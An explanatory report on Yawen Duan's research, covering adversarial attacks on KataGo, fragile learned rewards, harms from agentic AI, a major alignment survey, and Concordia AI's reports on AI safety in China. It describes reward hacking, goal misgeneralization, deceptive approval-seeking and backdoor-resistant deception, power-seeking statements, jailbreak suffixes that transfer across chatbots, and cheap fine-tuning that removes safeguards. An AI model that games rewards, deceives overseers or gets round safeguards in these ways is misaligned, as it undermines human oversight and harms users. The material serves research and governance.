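# Yawen Duan's work on AI alignment and on frontier AI safety in China

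## Yawen Duan's career and early research on how AI systems fail, 2020 to 2023

Yawen Duan is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. He is a Senior Researcher at the Safe AI Forum and a doctoral student at the University of Oxford. He works on ways to evaluate and monitor the most capable AI systems, and on coordination between China and researchers elsewhere. He was previously AI Safety Research Manager at Concordia AI and holds a master's degree (MPhil) in machine learning from Cambridge, according to *Yawen Duan*, a biography from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

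Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise for AI safety and governance, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Its staff publish research on AI safety in China and work on Track 2 dialogues, which are international talks among non-officials, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. The Safe AI Forum is a US non-profit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss extreme risks from AI, according to the forum's *Our mission*. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that the forum began in 2023 as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI and had become independent by May 2025.

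Only rough dates are available for Duan's moves. Two papers from early 2023 list him at Cambridge. At Concordia he led the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a joint project with Shanghai AI Lab. The bibliography *Yawen Duan* dates a technical report on the framework to July 2025. His move to the Safe AI Forum is probably recent, because MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still has "Concordia AI" above a biography that places him at the Forum. He mentors MATS fellows, and the research topics in MATS's *Safe AI Forum* include reporting standards for AI incidents and practical areas for cooperation between China and the West.

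His first papers had little to do with safety. He was joint first author of two papers on the automated design of neural networks. *CATCH* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) presented a search method that carries over from one task to another, and *TransNAS-Bench-101* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provided a dataset of how different networks perform on seven vision tasks.

### Alignment and reward

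By 2022 Duan was working on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Much of the difficulty comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The rule that assigns the score, called the reward function, is meant to represent what the designers want, but it often does so poorly.

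Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the training reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which Duan co-wrote, gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The programmers trained a system to maximise its score, expecting it to finish the race, but it got a high score by leaving the track and going round in circles. The paper also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which larger models or longer training led to abrupt increases in reward hacking, since a more capable system is better at finding flaws in its reward.

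### An attack on a superhuman Go program

An AI system might still fail even if its reward is exactly right and it is far better than any human at earning it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because winning is precisely what its designers want and learning by playing against itself should already have exposed the easy weaknesses.

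KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue. Each step is called a "visit", and more visits per move mean stronger play.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started as a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need access to its weights, the numbers inside it. Because a random player loses nearly every game against KataGo, they began with early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate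 rose. At the end, they also increased the amount of search KataGo did.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games this way, after training on 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The researchers then blocked the tactic with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

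So they repeated the attack against the patched program. This time the adversary learned to steer KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

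The adversary won by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo, not by playing better Go. Human amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. For most of a lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One author, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same author won even after giving the bot nine free stones.

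Duan's share of this work was small. According to the contribution statement, he did some of the initial experiments and investigated a board position that his co-author Michael Dennis had developed and that had inspired the project.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded within weeks of the first version of the paper. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions in the middle of a ring attack. The original adversary became less effective, winning none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits per move. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different ring.

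*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined defences more systematically. Duan was not one of its five authors, though four of them had worked on the first paper. They studied KataGo's practice positions, then nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train, and finally a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small local patches, and Wu had suggested that this was why it misjudged large rings. A vision transformer does not process the board in that way. The authors trained new attackers against each finished defence.

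| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | KataGo needlessly gives away two stones; no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker with no part in the rounds | 512 | 81% |
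| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. An attacker that took no part in the nine rounds won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the defender's compute, and every defence in the table still had a weakness that a human player would avoid. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against one known attack takes little compute, but finding new attacks to train against takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side. The transformer failed too, so they suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and may never see a ring attack.

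Wang and colleagues admit that Go programs could be unusually fragile. Some related evidence comes from language models. FAR.AI's *Yawen Duan*, which lists his publications with the organisation, includes a 2025 study that concluded that the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and several leading American models are easy to remove. But that study concerned models that outsiders can retrain, which is a much greater advantage than the Go adversary had.

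### Rewards learned from human preferences

The rules of Go define the reward, but for most tasks nobody can write down an exact one, and hand-written attempts often miss what the designer meant. Developers often have the system learn the reward from human judgements instead, and already use this method to make language models more helpful and less harmful. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines how good these learned rewards are. Duan was joint first author with Lev McKinney and did the work during an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

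The method runs in a loop. A partly trained agent acts, and the software stores short clips of its behaviour. A judge sees two clips and says which is better. A neural network learns a reward that fits these choices, the agent trains on that reward, and the loop starts again. To link rewards to choices, the method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons. If R(A) is the total reward in clip A and R(B) the total in clip B, then

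P(judge prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the network assigns a total reward of 2 to clip A and 1 to clip B, the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that the judge prefers A. If the judge did prefer A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the totals were reversed, the probability of the judge's choice would be 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, and training would push A's reward up and B's down. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The comparisons constrain the reward only for behaviour that resembles something in the clips, and for other behaviour the network can output almost any number.

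Researchers had mostly judged this method by how well the agent trained inside the loop behaved. McKinney and colleagues, who call this agent the sampler, thought this test was too lenient. The sampler was trained alongside the reward, and its good behaviour may depend on that history. Someone might later want to use the same reward to train a different agent, perhaps with a stronger algorithm. If that fails, the method has produced one decent agent but no usable reward. McKinney and colleagues therefore froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch (the relearner), and compared the two agents. They generated the judge's choices from a known true reward, using the formula above, so that they could measure how well each agent did.

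Duan designed and ran the initial experiments that showed this failure in continuous control, where an agent moves a simulated body. The published results come from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The authors varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of clip collection, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the samplers for longer improved their performance but made the relearners perform worse.

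Duan and co-authors hypothesise that a well-trained sampler produces almost nothing but good clips, so the reward network learns to tell good running from slightly better running but learns little about how to get from flailing to running. A new agent starts out flailing. The hypothesis is plausible and fits the clips, since those from the one-million-step runs covered good and bad behaviour far more evenly. But they did not find a significant effect of this kind in their simpler grid environments, so it may depend on the task.

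One of those grids, which McKinney built, shows another way the same failure can happen. It has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the true reward is for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stay there, so the clips show little of the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes assigns the outer room high values for no reason. A new agent may then go there and stay. Some relearners beat their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and ended with close to zero true reward. Averaging five reward networks mostly cancelled out the stray high values, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual way of testing would not have revealed the difference.

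The averaging has not been shown to work in general. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a simple linear formula, and the authors say that what helped in their small experiments may not help in larger ones. The test is the more useful result because researchers can apply it to any learned reward without a theory of why the reward is bad, provided they have the compute to train another agent.

### Harms from agentic systems

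A racing boat that goes in circles harms nobody. Chan and colleagues were concerned with systems that have similar faults and a good deal more room to act. Their paper, which appeared at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in 2023, contains no experiments. It is an argument that researchers should work out the harms of more agentic systems before companies deploy them widely. An agentic system is one that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. The authors treat this as a matter of degree, and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

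- underspecification: the operator sets a goal, and the system can reach it without instructions on how;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: it acts as if its purpose were to achieve some particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

The paper gives the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, which would save the user work but take away the chance to decide which papers matter. A factory robot, by contrast, can run for a long time without an operator, but it follows a fixed routine and affects only the product in front of it, so the paper calls it autonomous but not agentic. The paper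 leaves aside whether any such system is conscious.

They expected companies to build and deploy more of these systems because using less human labour would increase profits. They also pointed to military rivalry, scientific prestige and the lack of rules against such systems. Some agency might also appear without anyone planning it, as larger models gain new abilities.

The first group of harms is slow and spread across society. Social media companies use reinforcement learning to recommend content, and a recommender that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want, since users with some preferences are easier to keep engaged. The second group concerns power. People might hand over more and more decisions until nobody can explain, or easily reverse, what a system is doing on their behalf, or power could go to the small group that builds and owns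 the systems. Duan and co-authors also expected harms that nobody had yet identified. One possible source is reward hacking in finance or health care. Another is that a system might seek money or influence without being told to, because these make many different goals easier to reach.

The evidence for these claims is strongest for the slow harms, but several of those cases involve systems with little agency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harms of social media do not come from algorithms that plan over long periods. For systems that seek power, the main evidence was an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which further training made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or stay switched on. Chan and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

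Chan and colleagues argue that calling an AI system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. Some critics object to the word "agency" because they think it will make people forget that humans built the software, and let a company blame the system for the company's own decisions. Chan and colleagues share this worry but still defend the term. An employer, for example, can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee made the choices. They add that people who think software cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own.

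The employment comparison answers the objection as critics usually put it, but it helps less with harder cases, where one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a customer sets the goal. The authors want accountability for all of these parties, and for the commercial pressures behind them, but they do not say how to divide it.

The paper's forecast about deployment has held up well. In 2023 its examples of agents for the general public were early tools such as AutoGPT, which chained calls to a language model. By June 2026 software agents were common enough in programming that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites Chan and colleagues, could examine how developers supervise them. This is weaker support for the predicted harms, because Chan and colleagues feared that the human in between would disappear, and developers who supervise agents still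 fill that role.

Eleven of the paper's 22 authors, including Duan, are marked as having made major contributions to the writing, so none of its arguments can be attributed to him alone. The paper proposes barring systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and the military, an idea close to his current work. MATS describes that work as research on how to set risk thresholds and red lines (limits that nobody should tolerate crossing) and how to monitor agents once they are in use.

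## The alignment survey of 2023 and its journal version of 2025

Later in 2023 Duan co-authored a much broader work, *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which covers the whole field of alignment research. A team led from Peking University released it on 30 October. Its authors include several senior Chinese scientists, such as Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Zhu Song-Chun, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*.

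Duan is the seventh author and is listed with a Cambridge affiliation, but the newsletter lists him as a Concordia contributor, along with Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng. His share of the work is not documented, so the survey's claims should be attributed to all its authors. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank David Krueger and Alan Chan, who had both written papers with Duan earlier that year.

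### The case for alignment

The authors argue for alignment on the grounds that AI systems have a growing influence on society and bring growing risks, that misalignment is a major source of those risks, and that alignment research can reduce misalignment. A system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what people intend, which can happen without anyone misusing it.

Some dangers fall outside this argument. If a terrorist uses an obedient model to design a pathogen, the result is a disaster even though the model is aligned with its user. The authors treat such misuse as a problem for the broader field of AI safety, along with commercial races, in which a careful developer may skip safety work for fear that competitors will get ahead.

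According to the survey, misalignment has two main causes. One is reward hacking, as with the racing boat that went in circles for points. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. This can happen even if the reward is exactly right.

The usual example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. KataGo had the opposite weakness, because its skill failed even though its goal was right.

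Language models could go wrong in the same way. As long as people approve of a model's answers only when it does what they really want, a model that follows their intentions and one that tries to win their approval behave the same in training. A model that has learned to win approval may later mislead people when doing so gets their approval.

Some features make a system more useful and also make misalignment more dangerous. The authors call them "double edge components" and describe four:

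- situational awareness: a system that knows what it is and how people will react to it can understand requests better, but can also deceive people better;
- broadly scoped goals: a system that plans far ahead could be a valuable assistant in health care, but might manipulate people for the sake of its goal;
- mesa-optimization: the trained system itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on;
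- access to resources: websites and other tools let a system do more work and more damage.

They admit that some of this was speculative. One of their examples of deception comes from simulated evolution, where digital organisms evolved to reproduce more slowly whenever they were in a test environment. Selection alone produced this misleading behaviour, without any planning by the organisms, and training is also a form of selection.

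### The alignment cycle

The survey describes alignment as a cycle that developers repeat, starting from alignment requirements, which specify the properties a system should have, the settings in which it should have them and how to measure them. Forward alignment means training a system to meet these requirements. Backward alignment means gathering evidence on whether the system meets them, governing it accordingly and revising the requirements for the next round of training.

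The first part of forward alignment is learning from feedback. People can give a system labels, scores, demonstrations or comparisons between two outputs. Comparisons are quick to make, but they don't show how much better one output is. The survey illustrates this with an example from Casper and colleagues. Action A always gives a value of 1, while action B gives 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns from them may prefer A.

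Feedback also gets harder to give as systems start to do work that people cannot judge, a problem known as scalable oversight. Four of the survey's authors, not including Duan, explain several proposed solutions in a shorter Chinese version, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The arguments may help the judge, just as someone who cannot tell from a single Go position which side is ahead may be able to tell after watching the rest of the game. In recursive reward modelling, people use one trained system to help them evaluate a more capable one, and then repeat the step. A third method leaves the system uncertain about its reward, so it has to learn from people what they want and has a reason to defer to them.

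Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and recursive reward modelling works only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Neither condition always holds. The survey describes a system that writes mathematical proofs for a human evaluator. If false proofs can fool the evaluator, training on the evaluator's approval may reward proofs for being convincing even when they are false.

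The second part of forward alignment is learning under distribution shift, which aims to keep a system aligned when its inputs differ from those in training. The CoinRun agent needed this. Developers can widen the training data, for instance by adding inputs designed to make the system fail (adversarial training). They can also change the training algorithm so that the system relies on patterns that hold in many settings.

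Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance covers safety tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), checks on the system's values, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network. Because tests cannot reproduce every real-world situation, the authors also include governance, the rules that governments, companies and outside auditors make and enforce. Despite the name, backward alignment takes place before, during and after training.

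Suppose a company wants a model that answers patients' questions about medicines. It requires the model never to recommend more than the maximum dose and to refer emergencies to a doctor. It writes 1,000 test questions to check both requirements. Pharmacists compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model on their choices. It then adds harder cases, such as misspelt questions and users who pretend to be doctors. In red teaming, testers find that the model gives in when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis, so the company retrains it and an outside auditor repeats the tests.

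After the launch, the regulator makes the company collect reports of errors. Many involve parents asking about doses for children, a case the original requirements did not mention. The company now requires the model to ask for the patient's age and weight. Pharmacists compare a new set of answers about children, and the second round of training begins.

### The four objectives

The authors found no generally accepted definition of alignment, so they chose four objectives to describe an aligned system. The initials spell RICE.

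- Robustness: the system behaves as intended in unusual situations and under attack. A robust chatbot refuses to help build a weapon even when the user disguises the request.
- Interpretability: people can understand the system's reasoning, and the system does not conceal it. Engineers could then check whether a model that passes its safety tests is hiding a different goal.
- Controllability: people can direct, correct and stop the system. An agent halfway through a task accepts an order to shut down.
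- Ethicality: the system respects moral and social norms. A hiring program does not mark down applicants because of their ethnic group.

The objectives do not match the four areas of the cycle one to one, because the areas are kinds of work and the objectives are properties of the finished system. The survey sets out which objectives each line of research mainly serves and which it serves to a lesser degree. A selection shows the overlap:

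| Line of research | Area of the cycle | Main objectives | Secondary objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Learning from feedback | Controllability, ethicality | Robustness |
| Adversarial training | Distribution shift | Robustness | Controllability |
| Red teaming | Assurance | Robustness, ethicality | Controllability |
| Interpretability research | Assurance | Interpretability | Controllability |
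| International governance | Governance | All four | None |

Ethicality is the hardest of the four to turn into a requirement, because people disagree about values. One approach is to look for universal principles such as fairness, and another is to look for values that different cultures share. The survey describes difficulties with both. Work on universal principles remained theoretical, and an experiment by Bakker and colleagues showed that when a system builds a consensus from only part of a group, the people left out tend to disagree with the result. A worldwide vote would not be representative either, because 33% of people have no internet access, according to an estimate the survey cites.

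RICE was partly a response to the "helpful, honest and harmless" criteria that researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2021. The authors thought these criteria defined safety too narrowly and wanted to add robustness and controllability. The additions matter because a chatbot can be helpful, honest and harmless in ordinary use but still fail under attack or resist correction. However, RICE doesn't list helpfulness separately, and controllability covers it only in part.

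A group led by Xiong Deyi at Tianjin University had released its own survey in September 2023. According to Concordia AI, the survey divided alignment methods for language models into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between what designers want and the goal they specify. Inner alignment is the match between the specified goal and the goal the system's behaviour reflects. The boat race was a failure of outer alignment, and CoinRun was a failure of inner alignment.

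The Peking survey repeats two criticisms of the division between outer and inner alignment: researchers use the terms in different senses, and a developer may not need to solve the two problems separately to get a safe system. Learning from feedback corresponds roughly to outer alignment and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment, but the new names describe what developers do. Assurance and governance have no equivalent in the older scheme. The Tianjin group covered evaluation in a second survey, released on the same day as the Peking one, so the two teams differed less in coverage than this suggests.

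### International and open-source governance

The authors give two reasons for governing AI internationally. First, competition between companies and between states could lead them to release dangerous systems hastily, which would harm people everywhere, and agreements could slow that race. Second, the benefits of AI are likely to be spread unevenly, and poorer countries may miss out unless others help with education and infrastructure.

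The survey cites existing institutions as models of how this could work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change builds scientific consensus, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and assesses whether its members comply, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear energy. These are quite different jobs, and the authors do not choose between them or explain why rival states would accept inspection of their AI laboratories. They hope the precedents will provide the groundwork for a lasting framework.

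They go into more detail on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters argue that outsiders can find and fix flaws faster, and that openness prevents power from concentrating in a few laboratories. Critics argue that users can retrain a model for harmful purposes. An open model can also help people attack closed ones. Zou and colleagues used versions of the open model Vicuna to develop strings of text that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude when added to a request.

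The survey reports a prevailing view that releasing models posed no significant risk at the time. It recommends that developers measure how easily others could retrain a model for misuse, and that they release models gradually. There was already evidence that retraining was easy. In a study by Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, described in the same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor were enough to make open models produce harmful content, though the models remained useful for other tasks. The prevailing view therefore could not rest on the models' safeguards, but it could still be correct, because how much harm a retrained model can do depends on its abilities.

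### Reception and the journal version

The authors announced the survey on the forum LessWrong in a post also titled *AI Alignment* and asked readers to report errors and missing references. One reader called it "a grab bag of things" but liked the explanations of scalable oversight.

Later writers adopted the terms forward and backward alignment but changed what they cover. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes backward alignment as measures that limit harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, give a mathematical definition. They treat alignment as a process that changes a model's parameters, θ, and takes account of the distance

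‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

where ω is the target, such as a record of human choices, and the functions f and g put the model and the target into comparable form. If the changes to θ come before deployment, the alignment is forward. If they come during or after it, the alignment is backward. They list safety evaluations as backward alignment, but a test that leaves θ unchanged does not fit their definition. In the Peking survey, such a test is backward alignment at any stage.

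Rodemann and colleagues also object that the line between the two is often less strict in practice. In continual learning, for example, developers keep training a model as its surroundings change, so the same training comes after one period of use and before the next. The timing matters for their main argument. They oppose training a model on observed human preferences before release, because biases in the sample become part of the model and are hard to separate out. They would rather explain and correct the model afterwards.

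Ji and colleagues acknowledge that forward and backward alignment are not separate and that backward alignment can occur during forward alignment. Red teaming does both, since it tests a system and supplies examples for adversarial training. They also acknowledge that the boundaries of alignment are vague and call the survey's broad scope an explicit choice. This is a fair reply to the objection that governance lies outside alignment, but it does not clarify the line between forward and backward alignment. The distinction better describes two tasks, changing a system and finding out what it is like, than two successive stages.

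A 38-page version, *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, appeared online in the journal ACM Computing Surveys in November 2025 and in print in April 2026. It is much shorter than the preprint, which has more than 50 pages before its references. The authors had kept updating the preprint, adding the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023, and a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard training methods failed to remove some deceptive behaviours.

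The survey's idea of an alignment cycle is still current. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. The 2023 preprint's examples are more dated. Its best-known open models are Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, and its agents are early experiments such as AutoGPT. The preprint treats human feedback as the typical way to align a language model and stresses how hard it is to write good reward rules by hand. But DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason with rule-based rewards, as Rodemann and colleagues point out. Such rules suit tasks with checkable answers but do little to resolve the disagreements about values that the survey also covers.

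The survey's authors welcomed the variety of alignment methods because different approaches could complement each other. A more recent paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, questions this optimism by examining whether the methods might fail for the same reasons. If so, using several at once would give less protection than their number suggests.

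## Concordia AI's reports on the state of AI safety in China, 2023 to 2026

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, it was unclear for years whether Chinese scientists and officials shared some Western scientists' concern about extreme risks from advanced AI. In October 2023, the month the alignment survey came out, Concordia AI published the first edition of *State of AI Safety in China*. It was about 160 pages long and covered research, regulation, diplomacy, company practice, and expert and public opinion. Further editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026.

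Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the May 2024 edition, lists Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse as authors, but not Duan. They thank the entire Concordia team for feedback and analysis without describing individual contributions. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad signed Concordia AI's newsletter post announcing the 2026 edition, but that does not show who wrote the report. It is unclear whether Duan worked on any edition, so the findings should be attributed to Concordia and not to him.

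The reports cover frontier AI, by which Concordia means both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. They leave out autonomous weapons to focus on non-military risks.

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both what English speakers call AI safety (preventing accidents, misuse and other broad harm) and what they call AI security (protecting AI systems against attack). An official who calls for more of it might be worried about AI escaping human control or about hackers stealing data. Where the context doesn't show which is meant, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security". Its reports focus on safety and exclude topics such as data security, but they include the use of AI for cyberattacks and the resistance of frontier models to adversarial attack.

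### Counting papers

Concordia AI's staff built a database of papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, starting in April 2023. The database includes only papers that study frontier models, mainly large models or models for scientific research. Concordia acknowledges that this leaves out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Duan's early experiments would not have qualified, since Concordia classes even AlphaGo as low-risk narrow AI.

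The staff sort the papers into research directions, which they adapted from the work of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks:

| Direction | What it covers | Example from the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do | Making a language model "unlearn" unwanted knowledge (ByteDance, Fudan University) |
| Robustness | Withstanding attacks and other disturbances | Planting hidden triggers in shopping agents (Peking University, WeChat AI) |
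| Systemic safety | Wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | Testing whether models assist misuse of chemistry (Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese university) |
| Evaluations | Detecting hazardous capabilities | Testing models for power-seeking (Tianjin University) |
| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity (Peking University) |

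Another category covers other kinds of monitoring, such as checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. "Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in the survey Duan co-wrote, which included robustness, evaluations and interpretability in alignment.

Chinese researchers released nearly 15 of these papers a month in the six months before the May 2024 edition, compared with 6 a month in the seven months before that. Alignment was the most common research direction. Few papers were on interpretability, partly because the selection rule excluded work on smaller models, where much of the interpretability research was done. The 2023 edition had described extensive Chinese research on interpretability, particularly in computer vision, much of which the database would leave out.

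### Why the number of key groups fell

Concordia also lists "key" research groups, which have at least one researcher who was a senior author of three or more papers in the database. Senior authors are the last two or three people named on a paper, who have usually guided the research.

The October 2023 edition listed 13 key groups and the May 2024 edition listed 11, although monthly research output had more than doubled. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023 and merged two at Tsinghua University because Huang Minlie led the relevant work in both. It added four: ByteDance's Responsible AI team and laboratories at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities. To be included in 2024, a group needed three papers in the past year, a much stricter requirement than in 2023, so the fall does not mean that fewer groups were working on safety.

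Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reported much higher numbers. The numbers from the July 2026 edition come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Published | Papers | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 6 a month (calculated later) | 13 |
| May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month over six months | 11 |
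| January 2025 | 18 a month over 2024 | 24 |
| July 2026 | Around 36 in June 2025; 57 in April 2026 | 28 |

Tse wrote in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) that the number of frontier safety papers had more than doubled over the past year.

Output has clearly grown, though the exact amount is uncertain. The April 2026 figure is about three times the monthly average for 2024, but a single month can be unusually high, for example because of a conference deadline.

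The group counts are less reliable as a measure of growth. Concordia suggested that the rise from 11 to 24 might mean that more researchers were making frontier safety a main focus, since the number of papers had held steady during 2024. The rise could also reflect the longer period covered by the database, which was about 13 months in May 2024 and about 20 months in December. If Concordia counted papers from the whole period, a researcher who wrote one every six months would have had two by May and three by December, crossing the threshold without working any faster. The 28 groups of 2026 are comparable with the earlier 24 only if Concordia kept both the threshold and the period the same.

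The July 2026 edition describes a field that has become much more productive but still depends on universities, which house 20 of the 28 key groups. Shanghai AI Lab alone co-authored roughly one paper in ten. EconoTimes points out that these figures do not measure funding or the number of full-time jobs outside established institutions. In October 2026, Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

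Paper counts don't measure quality either, so in 2024 Concordia AI also looked at the senior authors' honours. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one senior author had received a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference or was among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and lagging, and they may reward earlier work that had nothing to do with safety. A better test would be whether anyone uses the research, but companies publish little evidence that they do. The research firm SemiAnalysis found safety test results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

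### Regulation

The 2023 edition concluded that China had powerful regulatory tools that it could later use against frontier risks but was not yet using for that purpose. Companies already had to enter some algorithms in a government registry and pass safety/security reviews. Chinese legal experts had drafted a national AI law that would build on the registry and require licences for riskier uses.

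The rules for chatbots show how strong these tools are. Since 2023, developers of chatbots and image generators for the public have had to register them with the government. A developer first tests the model against a bank of questions about risks. Regulators get access to the model before release and check how it performs, and the provincial and national authorities must both approve it. According to Concordia AI, the government had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

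The tests are mostly about content. They are based on a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in February 2024. It covers violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. Developers must also check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and at least 96% must comply. The document mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks but includes no concrete measures against them.

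*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk based on the 2024 edition, divided Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to softer measures such as voluntary standards. Most of the later progress on frontier risks has been in the softer layers. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and in September TC260 published a framework that discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks. In 2025, as Tse noted, China's national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics. TC260 then set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).

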